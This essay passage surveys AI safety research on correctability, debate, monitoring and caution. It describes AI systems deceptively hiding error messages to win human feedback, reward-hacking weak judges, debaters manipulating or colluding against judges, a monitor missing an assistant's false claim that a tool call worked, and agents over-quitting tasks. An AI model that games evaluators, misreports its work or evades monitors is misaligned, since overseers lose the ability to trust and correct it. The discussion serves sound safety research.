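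Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should make a system's uncertainty accurate, because an overconfident system will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be of little use. This is good advice, but the problem of *q* remains, since a system with an inverted concept may be overconfident without any sign of it.

### When each side knows something

The original game leaves out information asymmetry, a situation in which one party knows things relevant to the decision that the other doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side see only part of the situation. In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, while the AI knows whether the code for deleting them is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally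 likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for permission, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, because the human can then infer that the code is modern whenever the AI asks. So an AI that wants exactly what the human wants will sometimes act without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational.

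The researchers also prove two general results. If the AI knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't, it can always defer without doing worse. If the human knows nothing relevant that the AI doesn't, the AI never needs to defer. The second result fits the numerical example when *q* is zero, because 6 is more than 2.8. But the proof assumes that both sides want the same thing, and a positive *q* means they may not, so the result is no reason to trust a system whose concepts are in doubt.

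Giving the human more information can make the AI defer to her less. In one variant of the game, she at first sees only whether her system is version 1 or version 2, and the AI always waits. When she can see the full version number, the best plan is for the AI to wait for one type of code and run the other without asking. Letting the AI send more messages can also make it defer less. In these games, a human who reasons perfectly is never worse off for being better informed, but she may have less control.

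Garber and colleagues assume that asking is free, that the game lasts one round and that both sides know its rules. Because asking is free, their model leaves out cases like the patient under anaesthetic. It does include a version of the million bots problem, since an AI that could pass on everything it had observed could always defer, but one with a limited set of messages sometimes shouldn't. The model has no equivalent of the doctor's two questions, because its human is perfectly rational and responds only to the information in a message, not the wording, much like the judge whom the prosecutor has to persuade in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example.

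### Feedback from people who saw only part

Developers also train AI systems on people's comparisons of the systems' past behaviour. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the people comparing see only part of what a system did. The paper assumes that a person forms a belief about what probably happened and tends to prefer whichever record of behaviour she believes went better. Standard training methods treat her as if she had seen everything, so the system learns to do what looks good to her.

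Suppose that what a human evaluator sees is fully determined by what happened. Suppose also that a policy gets the best feedback from her but isn't the best policy, and that the best policy gets worse feedback. Lang and colleagues prove that the policy she favours then differs from the best one in at least one of two ways. It may lead her to overestimate how well things went, which they call "deceptive inflation", or it may do worse work to keep her from underestimating it, which they call "overjustification". In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages. If the human sees no message, she may think that the assistant never tried, or that it failed and hid the error. The less she suspects hiding, the more the training favours it. As an everyday case of overjustification, they describe a doctoral student who spends his entire weekly meeting going through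 last week's work in detail, which keeps his supervisor better informed but harms the project because it leaves no time to plan the next step.

Correcting for what people can't see helps only up to a point. When the researchers built a simulated human's limited view into the training, the system found the best policy in three of four small tests in which the standard method had failed. In the fourth, the feedback didn't contain enough information, because a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden errors. The system therefore couldn't learn how much the simulated human minded the hiding, however many comparisons it received.

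The medical adviser's patients are in a similar position. A man who chose surgery and recovered would have heard the same true sentences whether the adviser picked them for clarity or to lead him to surgery. Even if he cares which it was, he can't tell, so his rating can't reflect it. Collecting more ratings from patients like him wouldn't help, because they can't tell either.

### Helping people to judge

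The main reply is that people needn't judge alone. "Scalable oversight" means methods that let people supervise systems more capable than themselves, usually with help from other AI systems. In the best-known method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human or a weaker AI decides which is right. The mayor might not find the worrying pattern among a million assistants herself, but she might recognize it if an opposing system pointed it out. Debate could also help with the doctor's two questions, since each side would supply the description that the other left out.

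*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gives the most encouraging evidence about human judges. In the study, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technical developments. People chose between two statements, read a debate and chose again, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, which was sometimes the wrong one, accuracy didn't improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Groups of judges who decided by weighted vote went from 45.8% to 65.3%. The results with AI judges were mixed.

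These gains are real, but they started from a low point, and guessing would score 50%. In the numerical example, if a judge is equally accurate on good and bad cases, following her verdicts beats approving everything only when she is right more than 65% of the time. The comparison is rough, because Carro and colleagues chose their questions so that about half the judges would start with a mistaken general belief. They also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was too small to distinguish from chance.

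People who judge a debate between AIs can still be swayed by how the arguments are presented. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most versions, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers used only tricks that had swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical trick might have a smaller effect. However, a system trained to win debates would be rewarded for finding tricks that work.

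In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the model only had to convince the judge, it learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The trained model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. But this worked only because the researchers limited the length of the critic's arguments. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably teaches models to exploit the judge by default.

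Such methods may also become less reliable as AI systems grow stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison by Engels and colleagues of four oversight games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of a simpler form of help, in which people judged with AI assistance, and finds that judges are hard to help once they have seen the output of a system that is right most of the time.

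All the tests with reported accuracies used questions that have a correct answer, and whether an act counts as manipulation may not be such a question. That could count in favour of debate, because Carlsmith's standard is what humans would endorse on reflection, and hearing the best case for each side is a fair approximation of reflection. But the approximation gets worse the more often the judge falls for tricks, and researchers can't measure how often that happens without a correct answer.

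Armstrong objects that if one debater's gain is always the other's loss, each has an incentive to control the outcome by any means, including controlling the human judge or undetectably crippling its opponent. If their interests aren't strictly opposed, they can collude. He says he found ways to break several early versions of the idea, mostly by attacking the assumption of strictly opposed interests. Others repaired them easily, but he was not reassured, because a system in which people can't currently find a flaw may still be unsafe, especially after many repairs. The limit on the critic's length is a repair of this kind. Kenton and colleagues could check this repair in mathematics, where they had the correct answers, but nobody has such answers for what counts as manipulating a patient.

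## Noticing an unfamiliar case and acting with caution

A system can be careful about an unfamiliar act even if people can't say whether it counts as manipulation. To do this, it has to both notice that the case is unfamiliar and choose what to do instead. If the medical adviser sees nothing unusual in picking a wording that it knows will lead to surgery, it won't use any of the precautions its developers gave it. But noticing the difficulty won't help the patient much if every available action might do serious damage.

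Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* sets out a research programme on these two tasks. He imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on a clear worktop and now finds a vase there. The robot can't tell from its training whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. Developers could add vases to the training, but they can't add everything, and some of what the robot will meet doesn't exist yet. People also can't check every action of every robot in time. Plaut would rather have the robot recognize that it doesn't know, ask for help, and do something harmless until help comes.

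### Almost every case is new

A detector that flagged anything new would keep flagging cases indefinitely. Suppose the adviser describes patients by twenty yes-or-no features. There are 2²⁰ possible descriptions, more than a million, so 10,000 patients would cover fewer than 1% of them. Many later patients will have a new combination of age, history and symptoms, but this will almost never affect what counts as honest advice. A new feature that does matter may be hard to notice. For example, a man with an ordinary scan and ordinary questions may be the first patient whose choice depends entirely on the wording. The adviser therefore has to know which differences from its training cases matter for honesty, not just how large the differences are. Knowing this is a large part of having the concept of honesty.

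In CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to run to the end wall instead of taking the coin, the unfamiliar case also differs only slightly from training, by a few pixels that show the coin in a new place. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether an agent could notice this difference and ask for help. They trained one agent with the coin always at the wall and another, the mentor, with coins in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins and could get its next move from the mentor at any step. Under some rules, it asked when it was unusually uncertain, for example when the probability of its most likely move was lower than in 80% of training steps.

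These rules helped, but the agent asked mostly at the end wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it reached it. Detectors of unusual images did better. However, an agent that asked at random, with a fixed probability at each step, did better than all the uncertainty rules and about as well as the image detectors.

To see how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two further rules directly on the levels with randomly placed coins, which real developers could rarely do. With the rule that used the screen image, the agent asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With the rule that used only the first agent's internal representation, it asked more often without a coin (13.4%) than with one (6.1%), usually near ledges, where many of the coins lay. The researchers suspect that the first agent did not represent the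 coin at all, because running to the wall had always earned it the reward. A detector that relies on a system's own representation can't find something new that the system doesn't represent.

In a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026), which Plaut describes, the mentor took over for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. The two best rules were simple. Under one, the agent asked when its favourite move had a low probability, and under the other, it asked at random at each step. More sophisticated detectors did no better than randomly deciding at the start of each level whether to call the mentor.

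Asking at random at each step works somewhat like a time limit, because an agent that has missed the coin keeps playing and so has more chances to ask. With a 1% chance per step, the agent will have asked by step 50 in about 39% of levels and by step 300 in about 95%. Plaut points out that this works only because running to the wall does no harm. The medical adviser would get no such warning, because if it steers a patient into surgery, the conversation still ends on time and everyone seems satisfied.

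Language models represent far more of the world than these agents do, so they may not fail in the same way. Developers often use a second model, called a monitor, to flag unsafe conversations. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained monitors on data that left out seven kinds of misbehaviour, such as telling users whatever they want to hear, and then tested the monitors on those kinds. In one example, every tool call in the training data had succeeded, and the monitor had learned that such calls were safe. When a call failed and the assistant claimed that it had worked, the monitor did not flag the conversation. A detector that measured only how much a conversation differed from the training data did flag it.

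On average, the monitors caught 39% of the misbehaviour by themselves and 45% when combined with the best detectors. Adding a detector helped more than making the monitor 20 times larger. More than half of the misbehaviour still went undetected, and false alarms are also a problem. Suppose a combination this good checks 10,000 conversations, ten of which raise a real question about honesty, and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag four or five of the ten, along with about 100 harmless conversations.

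Feng and colleagues included safe conversations translated into Swahili to measure false alarms. They suggest that developers can add harmless but unfamiliar cases to the training data so that the detector stops flagging them. This works for Swahili because an honest answer is clearly still honest when translated. But if a case makes it unclear what counts as honesty, someone has to decide whether the case is harmless before adding it.

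### An algorithm that asks its mentor

A system that can recognize unfamiliar cases and has a good mentor may not need to ask for help very often. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves when this is possible. A catastrophe here is any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. In each of *T* rounds, the system sees a situation *x*, described by *n* numbers, and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. Multiplying the probabilities for the actions taken gives the system's chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round, and its "regret" is the gap between this chance and the mentor's. The system never sees the probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers.

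It starts with a list of candidate policies, which are different ways the mentor might be making decisions, and gives them all the same weight. Each round then goes as follows:

1. With a small probability, the system asks the mentor regardless of the situation, and lowers the weight of candidates that would have acted differently.
2. It picks a candidate, favouring those that have agreed with the mentor.
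3. It compares the present situation with recorded ones in which the mentor chose the action that this candidate recommends. If none of them is close enough, it asks the mentor and records the answer.
4. If one is close enough, it takes the recommended action.

At step 3, a situation can be familiar for one action and unfamiliar for another. Suppose the mentor has chosen the standard wording for hundreds of similar patients, but never chosen a wording for its effect on the decision. The adviser may then use the standard wording without asking, but must ask before choosing a wording for its effect.

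As *T* grows, the algorithm's expected regret falls to zero, and so does the share of rounds in which it asks. The number of questions grows no faster than about *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2), leaving out constants and logarithms. For a million rounds, that gives 100,000 questions if each situation is described by one number, but about 720,000 if each is described by ten. The algorithm may need fewer questions, but the guarantee is weak for complicated situations.

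The proof requires a limit on how freely the candidate policies can vary from case to case. A simple policy like "operate if the tumour is larger than a certain size" fits within such a limit. Plaut and colleagues show that without one, any system that asks its mentor in an ever smaller share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. To show this, they divide the possible situations into many small sections and choose the right action in each one independently. The system can't use an answer about one section to work out the right action in another, so it has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but the system makes so many guesses that the total risk can approach certainty.

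The mentor's reliability also limits the guarantee. A mentor with a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has only about a 37% chance of avoiding it in all of 10,000 rounds. In the doubtful cases that matter here, the mentor's answer may depend on how the system words the question.

Finally, the system's goals must give it a reason to ask for help. Plaut accepts that a system with bad goals would probably hide its uncertainty and avoid asking. He intends his approach for training, when developers would make the system uncertain about its own goal, like the robot in the off-switch game, so that it benefits from asking.

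### Whether an answer carries over

The algorithm's other main assumption is that the mentor's answers carry over to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call this "local generalization". Let *μ*(*x*, *y*) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action *y* in situation *x*, and let *m*(*x*) be the mentor's choice in *x*. The assumption is that some constant *L* satisfies

|*μ*(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − *μ*(*x*, *m*(*x′*))| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *x′*)

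for every pair of situations. In other words, using the mentor's answer from *x′* in situation *x* can add only a little risk if the two are close. With *L* = 2 and a distance of 0.01, it adds at most 0.02.

This is reasonable for many medical facts, since two tumours of nearly the same size usually call for the same treatment, but it is much less safe when a system has to extend a concept. Suppose the mentor approved a certain wording for one patient, and the next patient has the same age, scan and questions. The only difference is that he will choose surgery if he hears this wording and radiation if he hears another. If the adviser's description of the patients leaves out that prediction, the distance between them is zero, and the adviser will reuse the mentor's answer. If the description includes the prediction and gives it enough weight, the patients are far apart and the adviser will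 ask the mentor. Someone must therefore decide whether choosing a wording for its effect matters to honesty before the adviser can measure how far apart the two cases are in that respect.

Plaut and colleagues ease this requirement somewhat. A suitable way of describing situations has to exist, but the system doesn't need to know its details. It still needs to measure distances between situations, and the researchers suggest that an existing detector of unfamiliar cases could do this. That can go wrong in CoinRun, where a detector relying on the agent's representation might place a level with a misplaced coin very close to the ordinary ones.

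Developers could also ask mentors directly which cases they consider similar. A doctor who approves a wording could say whether she would still approve it if the patient were older, spoke another language, or would choose differently if the wording changed. Her answers would show which differences matter to her, and a handful of questions might cover thousands of patients. But this works only for differences somebody thinks to ask about.

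### Without a mentor

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider a system that has nobody to ask for help but already has a policy that works in familiar cases. In each round, it either follows this policy or abstains. They assume that abstaining is always safe and worth 0, while the value of following the policy is at most 1 and has no lower limit.

They also assume that the policy's value changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance. If *L* is 1 and the policy is worth 0.5 in the most familiar case, then at distance 10 it could be worth anything from −9.5 to 1. The system has to try the policy to find out its value there, because abstaining gives it no information.

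The proposed algorithm therefore draws a trusted region around the most familiar case and always abstains outside it. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of *T*, which is about 7 for a thousand rounds and 14 for a million. The algorithm divides the region into small cubes and follows the policy in each cube until the results show, even after allowing for noise, that the policy does harm there. From then on, it abstains in that cube. So it accepts some bad mistakes near familiar cases in order to learn, but avoids experiments that could be catastrophic.

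Liaw and Plaut prove that a cautious system's average loss per round, compared with always making the better choice, shrinks to zero over time if the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. They also show that an incautious system, which always tries its policy in the first round, can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. But if every situation is very far from the familiar ones, even a cautious system can't achieve a low average loss. It has no safe way to learn whether its policy works there, so it should abstain every time.

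This guarantee is weaker than the one with a mentor because it covers the average loss rather than the total chance of catastrophe. It also requires the system to know *L*, and so how quickly outcomes can worsen as cases become less familiar. The algorithm also learns from the value of its past actions. The adviser can observe whether a patient survives but not whether it manipulated him, so trying a doubtful wording on a hundred patients won't settle whether the wording was honest. When the doubt is about a concept, only the algorithm's rule to abstain in unfamiliar cases still helps.

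### Telling agents to quit

Current language models don't readily abstain, but a few sentences of instruction can change that. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models 144 simulated tasks with tools such as a bank account, a smart lock and medical records. The users' requests were well meant but left out something important. In one task, a user wants to move all his Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With ordinary instructions, an agent assumed the first was the right one and sent the money. When the researchers told it it could quit, it recognized the ambiguity but sent the money anyway. When they told it it must quit if it lacked the information to act safely, it stopped and asked which address to use.

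The researchers scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The first three rows below give the averages they report, except for the proprietary models' helpfulness. That figure and the last row are derived from the researchers' scores for each model.

| Instruction | Models | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| May quit | All 12 | +0.17 | −0.007 |
| Must quit if unsure | All 12 | +0.40 | −0.03 |
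| Must quit if unsure | 6 proprietary | +0.64 | −0.10 |
| Must quit if unsure | 6 open-weight | +0.15 | +0.04 |

Helpfulness fell only slightly on average, but some models lost more. GPT-4o's score fell by 0.31, while several open-weight models, most of which rarely quit, became slightly more helpful. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2. It lost almost no helpfulness, though its helpfulness score had been only about 1 to begin with. Bonagiri and colleagues think that agents mostly quit tasks they would have failed anyway.

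The gain in safety comes partly from how safety was scored. A language model rated how risky each agent's tool calls were, and an agent that quit before making a risky call got the full 3 points. The simulated tools included emergency dispatch and traffic control, where doing nothing could lead to deaths, but the safety score did not count that harm. The experiment therefore shows that instructions can overcome an agent's tendency to continue, but it can't show that quitting is safe, because the scoring already treats it as safe.

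The stronger instruction would also work badly for a more capable system. It required agents to quit if they could not rule out negative consequences for any of their possible next actions. A system that could foresee the distant effects of a trip to the supermarket could never rule out negative consequences, so it would quit every time, much as in the paralysis argument.

### Three fallbacks for one patient

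A fallback action is what a system does when it is unsure, and people expect that action to do no serious damage. The cellist's operation shows how hard such an action can be to find. Suppose the AI system is operating by itself and nobody can take over in time. It must either cut the nerve to his left hand or leave some of the tumour behind, which would shorten his life by eight years. His only instruction was to save the hand if possible.

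Stopping was safe before the first cut, but now it would leave the patient with an open wound. In Liaw and Plaut's terms, abstaining is no longer worth 0. The system could close the wound and wake him, which is probably what people would mean by "stop", but that takes skilled work and may raise new questions. Similarly, an agent that quits halfway through moving a company's files may leave them in a worse state than either the old arrangement or the new one.

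The system could instead choose the most reversible option, but which option that is depends on whether one considers the use of the patient's hand or how long he lives. Saving the nerve seems more reversible for his hand, because no one can restore the nerve once it is cut, whereas a surgeon can remove the rest of the tumour later. But the tumour may spread irreversibly in the meantime, and a second operation may carry another one-in-ten risk of death.

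Plaut prefers to speak of "irreparable" errors, because people can adequately repair some errors that they can't reverse. For example, a bank can repay a customer whose savings it sent to the wrong person. The cellist's case raises the original question again. If he gets over losing the cello, as the system predicts, he may later consider the damage repaired, but by what he cares about now, it never could be. The word "safe" raises similar questions. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) concludes that the more a robot can do, the more nuanced people's notion of safety must become. A system that falls back on "the safe option" in an unfamiliar case may therefore have to extend the concept of safety when it has the least guidance.

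A third approach is to look for an action that is acceptable under every plausible extension of the concept, or here, every plausible reading of the man's request:

| Action | Save the hand if at all possible | Save it unless that costs many years | Do what he will later be glad of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the nerve | no | yes | yes |
| Save the nerve and leave some tumour for good | yes | no | no |
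| Close the wound and ask him | yes | depends | depends |

The uncertain entries depend mainly on how dangerous the delay and a second operation would be. If both were nearly harmless, asking him would pass every test, and would also be a sensible form of stopping and the most reversible choice. If the second operation had a one-in-ten risk of death, a man who would readily give up his hand for eight more years could reasonably object to the delay, and perhaps no action in the table would pass. Comparing readings is still the best of the three approaches here, because it shows which medical fact the choice depends on and does not assume that doing less is safer.

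Its weakness is that the system has to decide which readings are plausible. If it leaves one out, it may confidently do something the man would have hated. If it includes too many, it may find nothing acceptable. Suppose a typical action has a 90% chance of passing each reading, independently of the others. With three readings, it will pass them all about 73% of the time, but with twenty, only about 12%. A system that can think of thousands of actions would still find some that pass all twenty, but these might pass only because none of the readings covers what is wrong with them. This is the nearest unblocked neighbour problem again. It would be safer to limit the search to actions that surgeons ordinarily take.

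The system has to take some precautions earlier, while stopping is still safer. It could check for doubtful questions before each step that makes stopping more dangerous, starting with the first cut. It could also ask the man in advance who should decide for him if a question comes up that nobody has discussed. That person could wait next to the operating theatre and answer a question about the nerve within a minute, even though nobody had foreseen the problem.

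## Training AI systems to extend concepts as people would endorse

When a system compares several readings of a patient's request, it has to judge which are plausible, and it can't do this just by being cautious. If developers want it to judge as people do, they have to teach it how people extend their concepts. The best-known account of how people do this is that they search for reflective equilibrium.

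### Reflective equilibrium on one case

Carlsmith describes a person going back and forth between her judgments about cases and a principle meant to explain them. Her judgments carry a lot of weight, but she can give one up if keeping it would require her to give up too much elsewhere. Being simple or appealing in itself also counts in a principle's favor.

Suppose a doctor wants a principle for honest advice and starts from five cases. She first tries "advice is honest if it is true and creates no false beliefs". The table compares her judgments with the results of applying this principle and two stricter versions.

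| Case | Her judgment | True, no false beliefs | Also: no predicting reactions | Also: no choosing words for the treatment they lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A surgeon says nobody dies from the operation | dishonest | dishonest | dishonest | dishonest |
| She says she never lost a patient on the table, though several died later | dishonest | dishonest | dishonest | dishonest |
| A doctor gives survival figures first, not knowing what the man will choose | honest | honest | honest | honest |
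| The adviser picks a true wording because it leads to surgery | dishonest | honest | dishonest | dishonest |
| The adviser rewords "five-year survival" because it predicts he will misread it | honest | honest | dishonest | honest |

The first principle conflicts with her judgment about the adviser that steers the man into surgery. She is fairly sure of that judgment, so she revises the principle to forbid predicting his reactions. But the revised principle also rules out an adviser that prevents a misunderstanding, so she revises it again. The version in the last column fits all five cases.

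Then she considers a sixth. The standard wording will lead the man to a treatment he will bitterly regret, and another true wording would not. She is inclined to call it honest to switch, but her principle forbids it. Suppose this judgment has a weight of 2 for her, while adding an exception to the principle costs 3 in simplicity. The exception would leave her 1 point worse off, so she keeps the principle and gives up the judgment. A colleague who gives the same judgment a weight of 5 gains 2 points by adding the exception. Both have followed the procedure correctly and reached an equilibrium, but their advisers would treat this patient differently. (Nobody reasons with such numbers, but people do weigh judgments against simplicity.)

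An AI system could carry out these steps in seconds. People would still have to supply the starting judgments and decide how much each judgment, and simplicity, should count. A system that weighted these differently could reason without error and still reach a principle that people reject.

One commenter on Carlsmith's essay suspects that it would be a mistake to build reflective equilibrium into the definition of human-like philosophy, and points to critics such as the philosophers Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan. Reflective equilibrium seeks a fit between principles and judgments, but on the rival "foundationalist" view, some moral claims have support that doesn't depend on fitting our other judgments. The criticism matters in practice because a system that had learned from sales calls might start from the judgment that steering customers is fine, and then find a principle that fits it perfectly.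 Carlsmith says only that philosophers typically work by seeking such a fit.

### Knowing how and actually doing it

Carlsmith divides the training problem into capability and disposition. A system has the capability for human-like philosophy if it is good at the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection, and the disposition if it reasons that way when it makes decisions.

He expects sufficiently advanced systems to get the capability without special effort. A superintelligent system facing a dilemma about manipulation could work out how people would extend their ethics to that dilemma, and would know this far better than they do. The danger is that it would decide in some other way. He also sees a reason to work on capability. Researchers will rely on earlier, weaker systems for safety research, and may need those systems to be good at philosophy sooner than they otherwise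 would be.

Carlsmith regards disposition as one case of the general problem of getting a system's best work on questions where people struggle to check the answer. Philosophy may be an especially hard case. When people argue about whether a new technology is safe, some ways of reasoning predict better than others, and even an alien species would probably arrive at similar ones, so training on many such tasks might teach a system to reason well about safety. But if the human way of extending "honest" depends on accidents of human psychology, there is less reason to expect training on other subjects to produce it. Carlsmith is not sure how much this matters, since he doesn't know how peculiar to humans our philosophical habits are.

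The other reason is that developers can get feedback on forecasts and safety arguments. They can grade forecasts about next month, or old forecasts about last year, even though nobody can yet grade one about 2040. They can also test a safety argument on a system that would do little damage if the argument were wrong. But in ethics, no later event shows that somebody extended a concept correctly.

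### Carlsmith's methods

Most of Carlsmith's proposals apply familiar training and testing methods to philosophy. He would start by collecting excellent examples of human philosophical reasoning, especially from people who had to extend a concept while making a real decision. For the medical adviser, a hospital ethicist working out what to tell a frightened patient would be a better example than a journal article on the nature of deception. He would also train systems in related skills: careful analysis through law, judging how confident to be through forecasting, and sensitivity to language through poetry.

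People can often recognize good reasoning that they couldn't have produced, so the best human judges could grade a system's philosophical reasoning even when it is better than their own. Once the judges can no longer tell whether the reasoning is good, developers would need scalable oversight, in which other AI systems help the judges.

Carlsmith also wants researchers to study what systems do when they reflect. They could let a system reconsider its values, or even modify itself in a secure setting, and observe the result. For example, they could give a hundred copies of the medical adviser the six cases above in different orders. If the copies settled on very different principles, those principles would depend on the order of the cases, when people would want them to depend on reasons. Tools for examining a model's internal processing could show whether it reached its verdict by reasoning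 that people trust. Carlsmith would use AI systems to help with all of this work.

Carlsmith reports no experiment that tests these proposals on philosophy. The last proposal also has a problem, because a system with bad philosophical judgment may be a bad judge of philosophy. He would first automate research whose results people can test, then use the resulting progress to get better at evaluating the rest.

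### Armstrong's three stages

Armstrong doubts that AI systems will gain this capability without special effort. He thinks that current language models lack "strong generalisation", the abilities that let people plan and act sensibly in novel situations, and that similar models will probably never develop it. He distinguishes three ways a system can extend its concepts to new cases. In naive generalization, the system just applies its existing categories to them. For example, an image classifier trained on pictures of wolves in snow sorts pictures by whether the background is light instead of telling wolves from huskies. In guided generalization, people keep correcting the system, so the good judgment comes from them. In explicit generalization, the system has its own reliable method of extending concepts, and human oversight helps but is no longer essential.

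Armstrong would want an explicit method even if smarter systems turned out to generalize well without one. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* warns that a system might know which action people would consider best and still choose another. With an explicit method, developers could make the extended values part of the system's goals from the start. Armstrong and Carlsmith disagree about whether the ability to generalize well will develop by default, but they agree that it is not enough.

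Armstrong's research program follows his account of how people handle a strange case. They notice that it doesn't fit their usual concepts, work out which concepts bear on it, and weigh those to reach a decision. He wants to build these abilities in stages. A system that could only recognize unfamiliar cases would already be useful, because it could stop when it met one. A system that could also select the relevant concepts could ask a person a much better question. The last stage is to weigh the concepts, reach a decision, and criticize and improve it.

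He thinks language models are already good at weighing concepts but poor at selecting them. Selection matters because the way a case is described can determine how it is judged. Someone can make slavery sound ideal by leaving out the central facts and dwelling on secondary ones. To resist this, a system has to judge which features are central, which people mostly do without conscious reasoning.

Armstrong therefore disagrees with Carlsmith about training data. A reader asked him whether he planned to collect excellent transcripts of people reasoning about new moral problems and train a model on them. He answered that such transcripts would help with the weighing, but that people don't notice an odd case by thinking it through in words. He compared this to social skills, which books can improve but can't teach by themselves. He declined to share details of his own plan, so outsiders can't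 yet judge whether it would work better.

### A coin and a chicken

The program has one early result. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong and his co-authors applied ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) to the game in which agents learn to run to the end wall instead of getting the coin. The ACE agent first trained on levels with the coin at the wall. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, storing images but receiving no rewards. By comparing these images with the training levels, the algorithm produced two candidate goals, corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin.

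The researchers tested two ways of using the candidates. A "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two scores. Another agent showed a person a picture typical of each goal and asked which was right, which gave it one bit of human feedback. It then practised in the new levels, using its own estimate of the reward. The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
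|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Prudent, pursues both goals | 65.42% |
| One bit of human feedback | 71.70% |

The last agent sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the wall. But the last agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and it closed only about 36% of the gap between always moving right and getting every coin (16.2 of 44.5 points). The algorithm is proprietary, so others can't easily check the result. Langosco and colleagues found that adding a few randomly placed coins to the training levels also helps. However, this requires developers to know in advance what to vary.

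The prudent agent did fairly well because its two goals hardly conflict. An agent can pick up the coin and also run to the wall, whereas the system operating on the cellist can't both cut the nerve and save it. The single bit of feedback was also easy to give, because everyone involved knew that the coin was the goal. CoinRun therefore tests whether an agent can find the possible readings of a goal, but provides little evidence about how it would choose between them when people are unsure themselves.

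In 2026, Armstrong tried an informal test of concept selection on a Claude model, Fable 5. The test adapts an old story in which Plato defines a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes responds by holding up a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's version, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. One listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this individual is not a real human, being small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener replies that the individual fits the definition.

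The model's response agreed with the second listener. It mentioned the similarity to the story and even suggested that a plucked bird would have been a better counterexample, but it never mentioned that the small, pale, stupid being might be a chicken. Armstrong takes this as an example of a system that reasons well about a description without checking whether the description is right.

He admits that the prompt was misleading, since "fellow" usually means a human, but future systems will receive misleading descriptions too. A commenter objected that a person at the scene would have seen a bird, whereas the model had only a few words of description. The objection is fair, and many human readers would probably have made the same assumption. The test used one prompt and one model, with no human comparison, so it illustrates the problem well but doesn't measure how common it is.

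The rest of the program is still a plan, including methods for the last two stages that would work on powerful systems. Armstrong says that grouping these problems under one heading is a judgment call, and that the best way to test that judgment is to attempt the project.

### Principles for cases nobody foresaw

Developers already give models written guidance for such cases. In the January 2026 edition of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating good judgment to setting strict rules, and that it tries to explain the rules it does set. Where the constitution needs interpretation, Claude should choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, taking into account the text, Anthropic's explanations and views about particular cases, and what Claude understands of the company's broader intentions. This is close to reflective equilibrium, starting from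 Anthropic's judgments.

Anthropic also limits what Claude may do with the results. Claude should keep a strong default towards conventional behaviour, and should suspect its reasoning if the conclusion seriously conflicts with values most people share. These limits would stop a system that had concluded it should deceive people for their own good. They help the medical adviser less, because doctors have no conventions for speakers who can predict what each wording will make a patient do.

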